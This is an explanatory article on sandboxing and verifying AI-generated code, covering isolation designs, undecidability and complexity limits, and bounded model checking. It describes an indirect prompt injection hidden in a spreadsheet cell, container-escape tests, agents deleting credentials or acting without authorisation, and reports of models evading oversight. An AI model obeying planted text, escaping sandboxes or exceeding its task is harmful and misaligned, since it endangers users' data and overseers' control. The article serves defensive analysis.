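# Verifying that sandboxed AI-generated code runs safely within bounded resources

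## What does it mean to run generated code safely?

A sandbox is an environment that lets a program act only through an interface chosen by the sandbox's operator. It is meant to protect the host, which is the machine and software outside it. Engineers use sandboxes to run untrusted code, meaning code that may do harm by mistake or by design. Web browsers run scripts from websites in sandboxes, and cloud companies use them to separate one customer's programs from another's. Large language models now produce untrusted code too. When asked to total a spreadsheet or fix a bug, a model writes a program, and the software around the model runs it within seconds, often before anyone has read it.

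Whether generated code runs safely is a question for both computer security and mathematical logic. Security engineers build the barriers around the code and look for holes in them. Theorists study what can be proved about a program or a barrier, and how much computing the proof takes.

### One run, from request to result

Suppose a user uploads a file of sales figures, `sales.csv`, and wants monthly totals and a chart. The model produces only text, so it cannot run a program itself. Instead, it writes a request, in a fixed format, to run a command. A harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, picks out the request and sends the program to the sandbox, where it reads the file and writes its results. The harness then collects the program's printed output, any error messages, a number that indicates success or failure, and the finished files. It passes the text back to the model,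 which either answers the user or writes another program. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this loop underlies a surprising share of the agents (models that act through tools over several steps) now in use.

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation describes a commercial service that gives each command a new, empty output directory. When the command finishes, the service returns the files at the top level of that directory, and anything the program wrote elsewhere stays in the sandbox. The program has 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk, one processor and no internet access, and in one mode each block of Python has 90 seconds to finish. Other providers set different limits. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* has between 1 and 64 GB of memory, while Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* describes a tool that stops after 30 seconds and does not handle files.

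No step in this loop requires a person. Anthropic's service normally runs every command and returns the result to the model within a single request, so a developer has no chance to read the program before it runs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting that never stops for approval and another that sends eligible approval requests to a second AI agent. Both companies also let a later request reopen an earlier sandbox with its files still inside. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the cluster software Kubernetes, recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination from one session into the next.

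### Three sources of danger

Ordinary error is the least dramatic source of harm, and researchers have begun to measure it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to clean up a folder of five files: two project files, two pieces of junk, and an old backup named `.env.old`. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but an overeager one also deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A test that checks only whether the folder was cleaned up would still give the overeager agent full marks.

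Estimates of how often this happens vary. In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless tasks led to actions that nobody had authorised, but the benchmark adapts its scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and exhausted resources in up to 14.5%. Those figures are maximums, not averages, but the second is a reminder that a program with no hostile purpose can still use up a machine's memory.

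Planted instructions differ in that someone intends the harm. A model reads web pages, documents and code written by third parties, and it cannot reliably distinguish content from instructions. Suppose one cell of `sales.csv` tells any AI system that reads it to post the whole file to a certain address. The model may write a program that does so, although both the goal and the method came from whoever wrote the cell, not from the user or the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such text overrode an agent's instructions and led it to use its tools unsafely.

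The remaining possibility is that the model itself pursues a goal its operator forbids and writes code to achieve it. Marchand and colleagues cite research in which models reasoned strategically about evading oversight when this served objectives they had acquired in training. They also cite developers' reports of models exploring the systems around them and exploiting faulty settings to finish a task. The behavior in these reports is harder to categorize because the models used forbidden means to pursue their assigned goal, which looks like a much more skilled form of overeagerness.

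*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) argues that the source of a dangerous action largely does not matter to a sandbox. A perfectly aligned model can still take a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents the action, and an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the layer below blocks the action regardless of intent. This holds only if the sandbox has no gaps. If it has gaps, the source matters a great deal, because an error reaches one by chance, while an attacker, or a capable model with a goal, searches for one. The source also matters for testing, because code written to cause harm can behave perfectly until the tests are over.

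### A written policy

"Safe" has no fixed meaning in any of these cases until someone writes down what the program may do. Without that, people have to judge the outcome afterwards. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harm by coding agents, reviewers decide whether an outcome fell outside the user's intended scope "under a reasonable reading" of the instruction. Deleting temporary files that the task generated may be fine, but deleting unrelated files from the same temporary folder exceeds that scope. People can apply this standard, with some disagreement, but a machine cannot check it step by step.

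A policy, in the sense that matters here, is a precise statement of which behaviours of the program are allowed. One run of a program is a sequence of events: it opens a file, reads some bytes, writes some others, sends a message, stops. A policy sorts every possible sequence into allowed and forbidden, with nothing left to a reader's good sense. For the sales program, the policy has four rules:

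1. It may read one input file, `sales.csv`, besides the language software it needs in order to run.
2. It may write only inside one output folder, `out`. Creating, changing or deleting a file anywhere else breaks the rule.
3. Once it has read any part of the input file, it may send nothing over the network.
4. It must stop within 10 seconds by the clock and use at most 512 MB of memory.

The third rule depends on order. A program may fetch a table of exchange rates and then open the file, but it may not send a request after opening the file, even if the request has nothing to do with sales. The rule is cruder than the user's goal of keeping the figures private, but it refers only to events that a machine can observe. Commercial systems have similar rules. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex may use the network to install software during setup. The service then removes any secrets from the environment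 before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. On a developer's own computer, the default policy blocks network access and writing outside the current workspace.

Operators can make such rules much more specific. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal policy, which lists the network destinations Codex may and may not reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

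The four rules leave out much that a user would want. A program can obey them all and still fill `out` with wrong totals or delete everything already there. If the operator had pointed the output folder at a directory containing the only copy of some credentials, the policy would permit the same accident as in the clean-up story. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on how agents execute code and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself. A proof that a run obeys its policy does not address those mistakes either.

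### Where the boundary lies

Sandboxes differ mainly in where they put the barrier between program and host. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files and devices, and runs with privileges that ordinary programs lack. To open a file or send some bytes, for example, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel in a fixed form. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports 15 distinct system calls for a trivial Linux program and cites a count of 224 for a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. A hypervisor runs below the kernel and lets several kernels share one physical machine, each inside a virtual machine that looks from within like a separate computer.

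The trusted computing base of a sandbox is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the sandbox to confine the code it runs. "Trusted" means only that the sandbox depends on these parts, not that anyone has shown them to be reliable.

Some sandboxes rely on a programming language's runtime, the software that executes the language, to isolate programs. A program can reach files or another program's memory only through operations the operator has enabled. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Java Virtual Machine both have features meant to isolate several workloads this way within a single operating-system process.

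WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that compilers can produce from many languages, and its designers intended it to be checked by machine before it runs. A WebAssembly program works within one continuous block of memory and, according to *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), cannot access addresses outside it. To open a file or read a clock, the program must call a function that the host supplies, often from a standard set named WASI. The block of memory and the list of supplied functions therefore define the sandbox's boundary.

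A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the system. Linux builds it from namespaces, which give the processes their own view of users, process numbers and network connections; control groups, which cap processor time and memory; and a filter named seccomp-bpf, which blocks chosen system calls. For the sales program, an operator would make only `sales.csv` and `out` visible, cap memory at 512 MB and set a timer to kill the program after 10 seconds. The untrusted code still calls the host's kernel directly, so the boundary is the system-call interface.

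gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel in between, and runs it in user space, where ordinary programs run. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives the example of `getpid`, the system call by which a program obtains its own process number. gVisor intercepts the call, looks the number up in a table of its own and returns it, and the host's kernel never receives the request. For some other calls gVisor does need the host, and then makes a small set of system calls on its own account; it never passes the program's call straight through. Resource limits lie outside its remit. For those, gVisor's *Security Model* relies on the host's control groups, so the 512 MB rule would rest on the host's kernel even here.

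A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud service Lambda, runs each workload in a separate microVM. The program may use every feature of the guest kernel because that kernel is untrusted too. The processor's support for virtual machines and the software that manages them isolate both from the host. Agache and colleagues report that a microVM starts running the program's code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead.

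Firecracker also shows how hard it can be to measure the size of a trusted computing base. In 2020, Firecracker itself had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced. But both depend on KVM, Linux's hypervisor component, which adds another 120,000 lines, and on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory and disk access.

Marchand and colleagues write that the largest providers typically run model-generated code in microVMs or under gVisor, while much open-source and local software relies on ordinary Docker containers. Product names don't reliably indicate which kind of isolation is used. For example, OpenAI uses the word "container" for what its documentation defines as a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

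### Proof and test

Verification establishes, by proof or exhaustive check, that a policy holds for every run covered, while testing checks only some runs. Both can be applied to programs and to sandboxes, so when someone claims that a system "runs AI code safely", it may be unclear whether the program or the sandbox was checked, and whether it was verified or only tested.

Write A for the set of runs that the policy allows, and let the input x stand for everything that reaches the program from outside, including the contents of the file. Then the two kinds of verification make different claims:

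- Verifying the program P means showing that, for every input x, the run of P on x belongs to A.
- Verifying the sandbox S means showing that, for every program P and every input x, the run of P on x inside S belongs to A.

A small bug shows the difference. Suppose the generated program saves its chart as `out/` followed by the name of the first customer in the file. It passes a thousand tests on files with ordinary names. But if the first customer is named `../notes`, the program saves the chart outside `out`, which breaks the second rule, because two dots in a file path mean "the folder above". Anyone who can add a row to the spreadsheet can cause this, even if the model never reads the row.

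A proof about the program would have to cover every name, including that one, so attempting it would expose the bug. A verified sandbox would let the buggy program run but refuse the write, so the user would get no chart but the policy would hold. One proof about a sandbox covers every program that later runs in it, whereas a proof about a program covers only that program, and a model may write a new one every few seconds. No general method can decide for every program whether it obeys the policy, a limit that computability theory makes precise. Proofs about sandboxes exist for particular designs and parts of designs. Both kinds of proof rely on a model of the machine, and the hardware and software in the trusted computing base have to behave as that model assumes.

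In practice, most assurance comes from testing. The developers of gVisor continuously fuzz it, which means feeding it unusual inputs to find bugs. Marchand and colleagues tested containers by giving AI models a command line inside one, placing the container in a virtual machine for protection, and counting an escape whenever the model read a file outside the container. Each of their 18 tasks contains a deliberately planted weakness. An escape proves that a model can exploit that weakness, but a failure to escape doesn't show that the model would also fail if it were more persistent or the container had a different weakness.

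### Two readings of "bounded resources"

The phrase can refer to the program. The sales program has 10 seconds and 512 MB, and the limits providers publish are of this kind. A program may stay within its time limit because it is written to finish in time, or because the sandbox kills it when time runs out. Both cases satisfy the fourth rule, though a killed program may leave half a chart in the output folder.

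"Within bounded resources" can also refer to the checker, the procedure that decides whether to approve a program before it runs. The checker also needs time and memory, and someone waiting for a chart will not accept an hour of analysis before a 10-second run. A useful checker for generated code therefore needs a time limit, perhaps a second or two, and must reject any program it can't approve within that limit.

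A tight limit on a program does not by itself make the program easy to check. A program that stops within a second may behave differently on each of an astronomical number of possible input files, too many for a checker to try one at a time. A program with no time limit can still be easy to check against some rules. If it runs forever but is written in a language with no network instruction, we can tell from the language alone that it follows the third rule, though it plainly breaks the fourth.

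## Can a checker decide in advance whether any program is safe?

A perfect checker would read the text of any program, finish in finite time, and correctly determine whether every run obeys the policy. For many policies, including some very simple ones, no such checker can exist. This follows from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### From halting to the boot sector

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Turing showed that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

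Suppose a procedure H could always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program P as input. D uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, D loops forever, and if H returns no, D halts. So when D is given its own text, it loops if H returns that D halts, and halts if H returns that D loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

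To connect halting with safety, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), use the example of a hard disk's boot sector, the area that holds the code for starting the computer. They model a program's memory as a row of numbered cells and let cells 0 to 511 stand for the boot sector. A program obeys the policy if there is no input on which it ever writes to any of those cells. A perfect checker for this policy would solve the halting problem, as the following construction shows:

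1. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Renumber M's memory so that it starts at cell 512. M now never writes to cells 0 to 511, and the change has no effect on whether it halts.
3. Write a new program N that ignores its own input, runs the renumbered M on x and, if M ever stops, writes to cell 0.

N reaches its last line and breaks the policy exactly when M halts on x. We could therefore use a perfect checker's verdict on N to determine whether M halts on x. The three steps are mechanical and work for every M and x, so a perfect checker would give us the procedure H that Turing proved impossible.

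The forbidden write is visible on the last line of N, and the only difficulty is telling whether the program ever reaches it. Suppose M tries the even numbers above 2 one by one and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. The checker would have to settle his conjecture to decide whether N is safe.

The same construction works for two of the four rules in the sales program's policy. If N's last line creates a file outside `out`, deciding whether N obeys the rule about writing is as hard as deciding whether M halts. If N reads `sales.csv` at the start and sends a message at the end, deciding whether it obeys the network rule is just as hard. The rule about time and memory is different because it limits how long M can run.

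### Rice's theorem

The boot-sector proof covers one policy, but in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about a whole class of properties. These are properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

The proof uses the same method. We can assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property, because otherwise we could make the argument about the opposite property. Some other program, G, has the property. We can build a new program that first runs M on x and then behaves exactly like G. If M halts, the new program computes what G computes, so it has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that recognised the property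 would again solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem extends this limit to any question about a program's output whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it ever prints a password, or whether its monthly totals are always right.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 internal states. Some questions about behaviour are also decidable, such as Hamlen and colleagues' example of whether a program stops within 100 steps. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 symbols of input, so a checker can try every possibility. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't cover the boot-sector policy either, because two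 programs can produce identical outputs while only one of them overwrites cell 0. Proving that policy undecidable requires either the direct construction or a version of the theorem that counts the record of a program's writes as part of its output.

### What running a program can establish

By running the program somewhere harmless, an operator can discover a violation but can't confirm that none exists. Suppose a tester simulates the program for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. Every input eventually runs for any given number of steps, so if any input leads to a forbidden write, the search finds it and stops. If the program is safe, the search never ends, and its results never rule out a violation one step later.

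Waiting longer does not help much, even with tiny programs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010. It has six internal states and two symbols. It starts with an empty memory, runs for more than 10^36534 steps, and then halts. If its last step were to write to cell 0, nobody could discover the problem by running it step by step.

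Reading a program can sometimes prove it safe when running it cannot. If the text contains no instruction that writes to memory, the program is safe on every input. But no single method of proof works for every safe program. Suppose a reliable proof system with machine-checkable proofs contained a proof of safety for every safe program. A checker could then alternate between searching for a violation and searching all possible proofs for one of safety. One of the two searches would always end, so this would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Gumbau Mezquita similarly concludes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system can be safe even though the framework for reasoning about it cannot prove that it is.

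### Viruses and permissions

Fred Cohen found the same obstacle in the 1980s when he studied computer viruses, programs that spread by inserting themselves into other programs. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) concluded that defence against them is infeasible in large classes of systems. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the core of the argument. Suppose a detector always decides correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone can then write a program that runs the detector on its own text and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". The detector is wrong about this program either way, because the program does nothing if it is judged a virus and spreads if it is judged harmless.

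This argument has a small gap. If the detector is itself a virus, any program that runs it spreads an infection, so the verdict "virus" is correct. Cohen also gave a proof by reduction from the halting problem, which doesn't have this gap.

The self-reference matters in practice because the program only needs to contain a copy of the checker. An attacker who can obtain the checker can build such a program, and can also privately test ordinary malicious programs against it until one gets through.

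Permissions raise a similar problem, but it concerns the barrier rather than the program behind it. Many systems keep a table of which user or program may do what to which file, and have commands that change the table, for instance by letting a file's owner share it. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that, "under surprisingly weak assumptions", it is undecidable in general whether a particular user or program could ever acquire a particular right from a given starting table. Rothstein outlines the method in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (2005). A permission system is made to emulate a Turing machine, with rights in the table representing symbols in the machine's memory and commands representing its rules. The right in question then appears only if the machine halts.

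Harrison and colleagues also found that the question is decidable for some restricted systems, such as those in which each command makes only one change to the table. It is also decidable for systems that cannot create new users, programs or files, because the table cannot grow and a checker can examine all of its finitely many possible states. In the simpler case of the sales program's sandbox, the operator fixes the permissions before the run. If the sandbox has no command for changing them, no right can leak through the table.

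### From undecidable harm to impossible containment

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theory to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest humans. Their "harming problem" is to decide whether running a program R on an input D will harm humans. To show that this is undecidable, they build a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and, if the machine halts, carries out a procedure that harms people. This construction differs from the boot-sector one only in its last line. The proof works if we grant that "harm" has a precise definition.

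The step from there to containment is weaker. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and "allows it otherwise". Such a strategy would have to solve the harming problem, so they conclude that containment is incomputable. But the proof only rules out a strategy that prevents all harm and never blocks a harmless run. A strategy that blocked every doubtful run would prevent harm, though it would not meet their definition because it would sometimes block harmless runs.

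Another assumption of the argument is that the superintelligence's programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. A sandbox is meant to remove such operations. If the interface gives programs no way to reach cells 0 to 511, every program inside obeys the boot-sector policy, and nobody has to check them individually. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this kind of isolation and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even minimal communication with a superintelligence cannot be guaranteed safe. That seems a fair point about harm to humans in general, since a person who reads a message can act on it, but it applies much less to a policy about disk cells or network connections.

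Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, and they conclude from this that whether it will do harm is undecidable. The conclusion doesn't follow from that ability alone. An interpreter for a programming language can also simulate any Turing machine, but if it never touches the boot sector whatever program it is running, it obeys the boot-sector policy on every input. Undecidability means that no one method works for every program, but a particular program may still be analyzable, and an operator who needs a sales report has only one program to assess.

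In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that in AI safety, as in cryptography, the worst case is the most informative one because it sets a lower bound on the resources needed to solve the problem completely. He grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and the sales program is much closer to that than to a superintelligence that rewrites itself. But the worst case still matters for untrusted code, since an attacker will pick whichever program the checker handles worst.

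Fox (2024) disputes a further claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is intelligent or harmful. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox finds that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. It may therefore be possible to decide whether a machine is contained or moral, depending on how the trait is defined.

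Alfonseca and colleagues seem to have softened their claim. Their 2016 preprint says that containment is impossible in principle, while their 2021 article says this of "total containment". The later version adds that approximate methods have made progress on other incomputable problems, and that the best to hope for here is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. It doesn't distinguish between approving a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one, although the first error is usually much worse.

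### Building only systems that halt

One way to avoid the problem of programs that may never stop is to build only programs that always stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from a finite set of parts and operations already proven to have the desired property. For example, an ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If every input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker can run the network on each one and judge the result.

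The proposal requires a fixed input length as well as a guarantee that the program halts. For the sales program, that would mean a limit on the size of the file. For any program M and input x, one can write a program that reads a whole number n, runs M on x for at most n steps, writes to cell 0 if M has halted by then, and stops. This program halts on every input, and it breaks the boot-sector policy for some n exactly when M halts on x. Without a fixed input length, a perfect checker for programs that always halt would therefore still solve the halting problem.

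Even with such a limit, there are usually too many cases to check. A one-kilobyte file has about 10^2466 possible contents. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checking is intractable and say that designers should keep systems to a tractable scale, suggesting 2^80 cases. Checking that many at a billion cases a second would take about 38 million years.

Melo and colleagues prefer to add a filter. A program called a judge decides whether each output is acceptable as the system produces it, and the filter replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This takes much less work, but it no longer decides anything in advance. It resembles a monitor, which watches a program run and steps in before a forbidden action. Melo and colleagues call writing the judge the main difficulty in practice.

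They also point out that the guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop. Each call to a language model may finish, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and nothing ensures that the whole process ends. They suggest a global counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the programs a model writes, so a network that always halts can easily write a program that runs forever.

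Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal gives only local answers. The proposal may settle the question for one fixed, finite system, but an AI that modifies itself could turn into any of infinitely many others, and no procedure certifies safety across all of them. This is a serious objection to a permanent certificate for a self-modifying AI. The objection matters less for a program that runs once and is discarded, because the operator needs only a local answer. If the model writes another program, the checker can examine that one too.

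### What an incomplete checker can do

A sound checker never approves an unsafe program, though it may reject safe ones. The results above don't rule out a sound checker that always finishes. For example, a checker that rejects every program is sound and always finishes, but is useless. The practical aim is a sound checker that approves as many safe programs as possible.

When a policy is undecidable, a checker can still enforce what Hamlen and colleagues call a conservative approximation of it. Suppose the policy is that a program must eventually stop, which is undecidable. A checker could instead approve only programs that stop within 100 steps, which is decidable. Every program it approves obeys the policy, but it also rejects programs that would have stopped later.

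For the boot-sector policy, a crude checker could scan a program's text once and approve it only if every write instruction names a fixed cell numbered 512 or higher. It would reject every program N from the halting construction on reaching the write to cell 0, without determining whether M halts. Some of those programs are harmless because M runs forever, but few users need a program whose last line overwrites the boot sector.

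Other rejections are more of a nuisance. Suppose a program writes to cell 512 + k, where k is a count that starts at zero and only goes up. The program is safe, but the crude checker rejects it because the cell number isn't fixed. A better checker could track the range of values k can take. Or the program's author could add a line just before the write that stops the program if the cell number is below 512. A checker that recognises this pattern could then approve the program without any other information about k.

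Language models can easily make such repairs. For example, the sales program's earlier bug let a customer named `../notes` redirect the chart to a different folder. A sound checker would reject that program because the file name depends on unknown input. If the harness passes the reason back to the model, the model can rewrite the program to save the chart as `out/chart.png`, and the checker can then approve it. The halting problem isn't an obstacle here because the task doesn't require a program that is hard to analyse.

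A sound checker also remains sound with a time limit if it rejects any program it hasn't finished checking, because the only mistake this can cause is rejecting a safe program. By contrast, a virus scanner that allows anything it doesn't recognise will let through malicious code that is unfamiliar to it.

Any sound checker that always finishes must reject some safe programs, as Cohen's self-referential program shows. The program runs the checker on its own text, writes to cell 0 if the checker approves, and otherwise stops. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the checker must reject it. The program then stops without doing any harm, so the checker has rejected a safe program. The checker's developers could add this program to a list of exceptions, but that would create a new checker, and the same construction would produce a safe program that the new one rejects. Every such checker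 can therefore be improved to approve more safe programs, but never all of them. The theory doesn't determine how many of the programs that models actually write would be rejected. That number depends on the language, the policy and the quality of the checker, and has to be measured.

Checking in advance has practical advantages even when a monitor could enforce the same policy. Hamlen and colleagues point out that an advance check doesn't slow the program down as it runs, while a monitor usually does. A monitor may also detect a violation late in a run, when someone has to undo the work already done. If a checker rejects the sales program before it runs, `out` is unchanged.

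## What changes when time and memory are limited?

The boot-sector proof relied on a program M that might run forever. If a sandbox stops every program after T steps, any violation must happen within those steps, so a checker can always determine whether one occurs. Depending on how much the checker has to cover, this can take anywhere from a few seconds to far longer than the age of the universe.

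### One input or all of them

For one program and one known input, the checker can run the program for T steps somewhere harmless and watch what it does. This check takes about as long as the real run, which for the sales program is 10 seconds, or 10 billion steps on a processor that performs a billion simple steps a second. The harness already has `sales.csv` and could test the program on a copy. But the input also includes the time of day and any random numbers, so a program that reads the clock can behave well in the trial and misbehave in the real run a minute later.

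Checking every input takes far longer than checking one, because a program with n bits of input must be run 2^n times. For 64 bits, enough for eight characters of text, a checker that completed a billion runs per second would need about 585 years, and each additional bit would double that time.

Nobody knows whether a cleverer method could always avoid this much computation. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, for example as the square or cube of that length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that an efficient algorithm can confirm. "Does some input make this program break the policy within T steps?" is in NP because the bad input is the evidence, and an efficient algorithm can confirm it by running the program for up to T steps. This run counts as efficient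 if T is written in unary, as a row of T strokes, because the question is then at least as long as the run.

This question is also as hard as any in NP. Any logical formula made from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be turned into a program that reads one bit for each variable, evaluates the formula, and writes to cell 0 if the result is true. This program can break the boot-sector policy exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, and an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Theorists call a question NP-complete if it is in NP and is as hard as any question in NP.

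Deciding whether a program is safe on all inputs is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some input makes the program unsafe. One bad input proves a program unsafe, and anyone can confirm this by running the program on it. A safe program may have no comparably short proof of its safety, and most theorists expect that no proof system has one for every safe program.

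### Limited memory

A memory limit makes halting decidable even without a time limit. Suppose a program has m bits of memory, including the record of which instruction comes next, and receives no new input while it runs. Its memory can be in at most 2^m states. Each state determines the next, so if a state ever recurs, the program loops forever. The program therefore either stops within 2^m steps or never stops, and if it ever commits a violation, the first one happens within 2^m steps.

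A checker can simulate a program that has m bits of memory and count its steps until the count reaches 2^m. The counter needs about m bits, so the check uses roughly twice the program's memory, however long the check runs. Deciding whether such a program breaks a policy is PSPACE-complete, where PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is therefore at least as hard as anything in NP, and possibly harder.

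This method is impractical because there are too many possible states to check. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. For the sales program's 512 MB, the number of states has more than a billion digits. Strictly speaking, the halting problem is decidable for every real computer, because its memory is finite. But Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that numbers this large should make us suspicious of arguments based only on a machine being finite.

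### No general shortcut

People normally write a time limit in digits rather than as a row of strokes. Ten billion takes 11 digits, and each further digit makes the run ten times longer, so a short question can describe an enormously long run. When the limit is written in digits, even the question about a single known input is complete for EXPTIME, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in time exponential in the question's length. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME-complete questions have no efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete questions.

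That proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It states, roughly, that an algorithm with more time can solve problems that no algorithm can solve with much less. A version of Turing's argument with a time limit shows why this matters for checkers:

1. Suppose a checker K always correctly predicts whether a program will write to cell 0 within T steps, and needs far fewer than T steps to do so.
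2. Write a program D that runs K on D's own text. If K predicts a write, D stops without writing. If K predicts no write, D immediately writes to cell 0.
3. K finishes early, so D still has time to do the opposite of what K predicted. K is wrong about D.

The argument applies only to checkers that take fewer than about T steps, because D would run out of time before it could contradict a slower checker's prediction. So no checker can predict every run much faster than by carrying it out. A checker can still be much faster on particular programs. For example, if a program counts to ten billion and stops, a checker can determine from its code that the program is harmless.

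For the sales program, EXPTIME is a smaller problem than NP, although it sounds harder. One run on one file takes at most 10 seconds, while trying every value of even a 64-bit input would take centuries. A practical checker therefore mainly needs to avoid trying inputs one at a time.

### Unrolling a loop

Bounded model checking reasons about many inputs at once, for runs up to a chosen length. Suppose a program reads a whole number n between 0 and 255 and then clears some cells, working down from cell 515:

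```
i = 515
while n > 0:
    write 0 to cell i
    i = i - 1
    n = n - 1
```

The boot sector still occupies cells 0 to 511. A checker might start with a bound of k = 4 passes through the loop:

1. It unrolls the loop, replacing it with four copies of the three indented lines. Each copy takes effect only if n is still above zero.
2. It gives the variables new names in each copy, so that i₁ = 515, i₂ = i₁ − 1 and so on. It then writes a logical formula that is true exactly when one of the copies takes effect and writes to a cell below 512.
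3. It gives the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The four writes go to cells 515, 514, 513 and 512, so no value of n works.
4. It checks whether four copies were enough by asking the solver for a value of n that needs a fifth pass. The solver finds n = 5, so the program may still break the policy on a longer run.

The checker tries again with k = 5. The fifth write goes to cell 511, and the solver finds that n = 5 causes a violation. The program is unsafe, and running it with n = 5 reproduces the violation.

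Suppose a new line before the loop reduces n to 4 if it is larger. With four copies of the loop body, the solver now finds no violation and no value of n that needs a fifth pass. These two results prove that the program is safe for every n. The proof would be about as easy if n had 64 bits, because the solver only has to show that n can't be both at most 4 and at least 5.

Solvers don't always find such a short argument. They have to solve the satisfiability problem, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and an attacker can aim for that case. For example, a program could compute a cryptographic hash of its input, using a function designed to be infeasible to reverse, and write to cell 0 only if the hash has a particular value. The program is short and each run is fast, but a solver can prove it unsafe only by finding an input that produces that value, which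 requires reversing the hash.

A time limit also gives a sufficient value of k. If each pass takes at least four steps and the sandbox stops the program after 1,000 steps, 250 copies are always enough. With a limit of 10 billion steps, the same calculation gives 2.5 billion copies, which is far too many for a solver to handle.

### Proof for any number of passes

Suppose a program writes to one cell for each row of a file, starting at cell 512 and moving up by one each time. A proof for k rows doesn't cover a file with k + 1 rows, and the file's length may be unknown when the checker runs.

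The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. "i is at least 512" is an invariant here, and the proof has three parts:

- It is true at the start, when i = 512.
- If it is true before a pass, it is true after it, because adding 1 to a number that is at least 512 gives another such number.
- Whenever it is true, the next write is outside the boot sector.

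This covers files of any length without unrolling the loop. But the second part can fail on a real machine. If the machine stores i in 32 bits, adding 1 to the largest value, 4,294,967,295, gives 0, and the next write overwrites the boot sector. A checker with an accurate model of the machine would find this failure. The author could then make the loop stop when i reaches 100,000, and "i is between 512 and 100,000" would be a valid invariant.

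Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one. Sometimes the obvious invariant is true but too weak for the proof to work. Suppose a loop writes to the memory cell at address a and then swaps a and b, which start at 600 and 700. The invariant "a is at least 512" is always true, but we can't prove it one pass at a time, because the next value of a is the current value of b, and the invariant doesn't restrict b.

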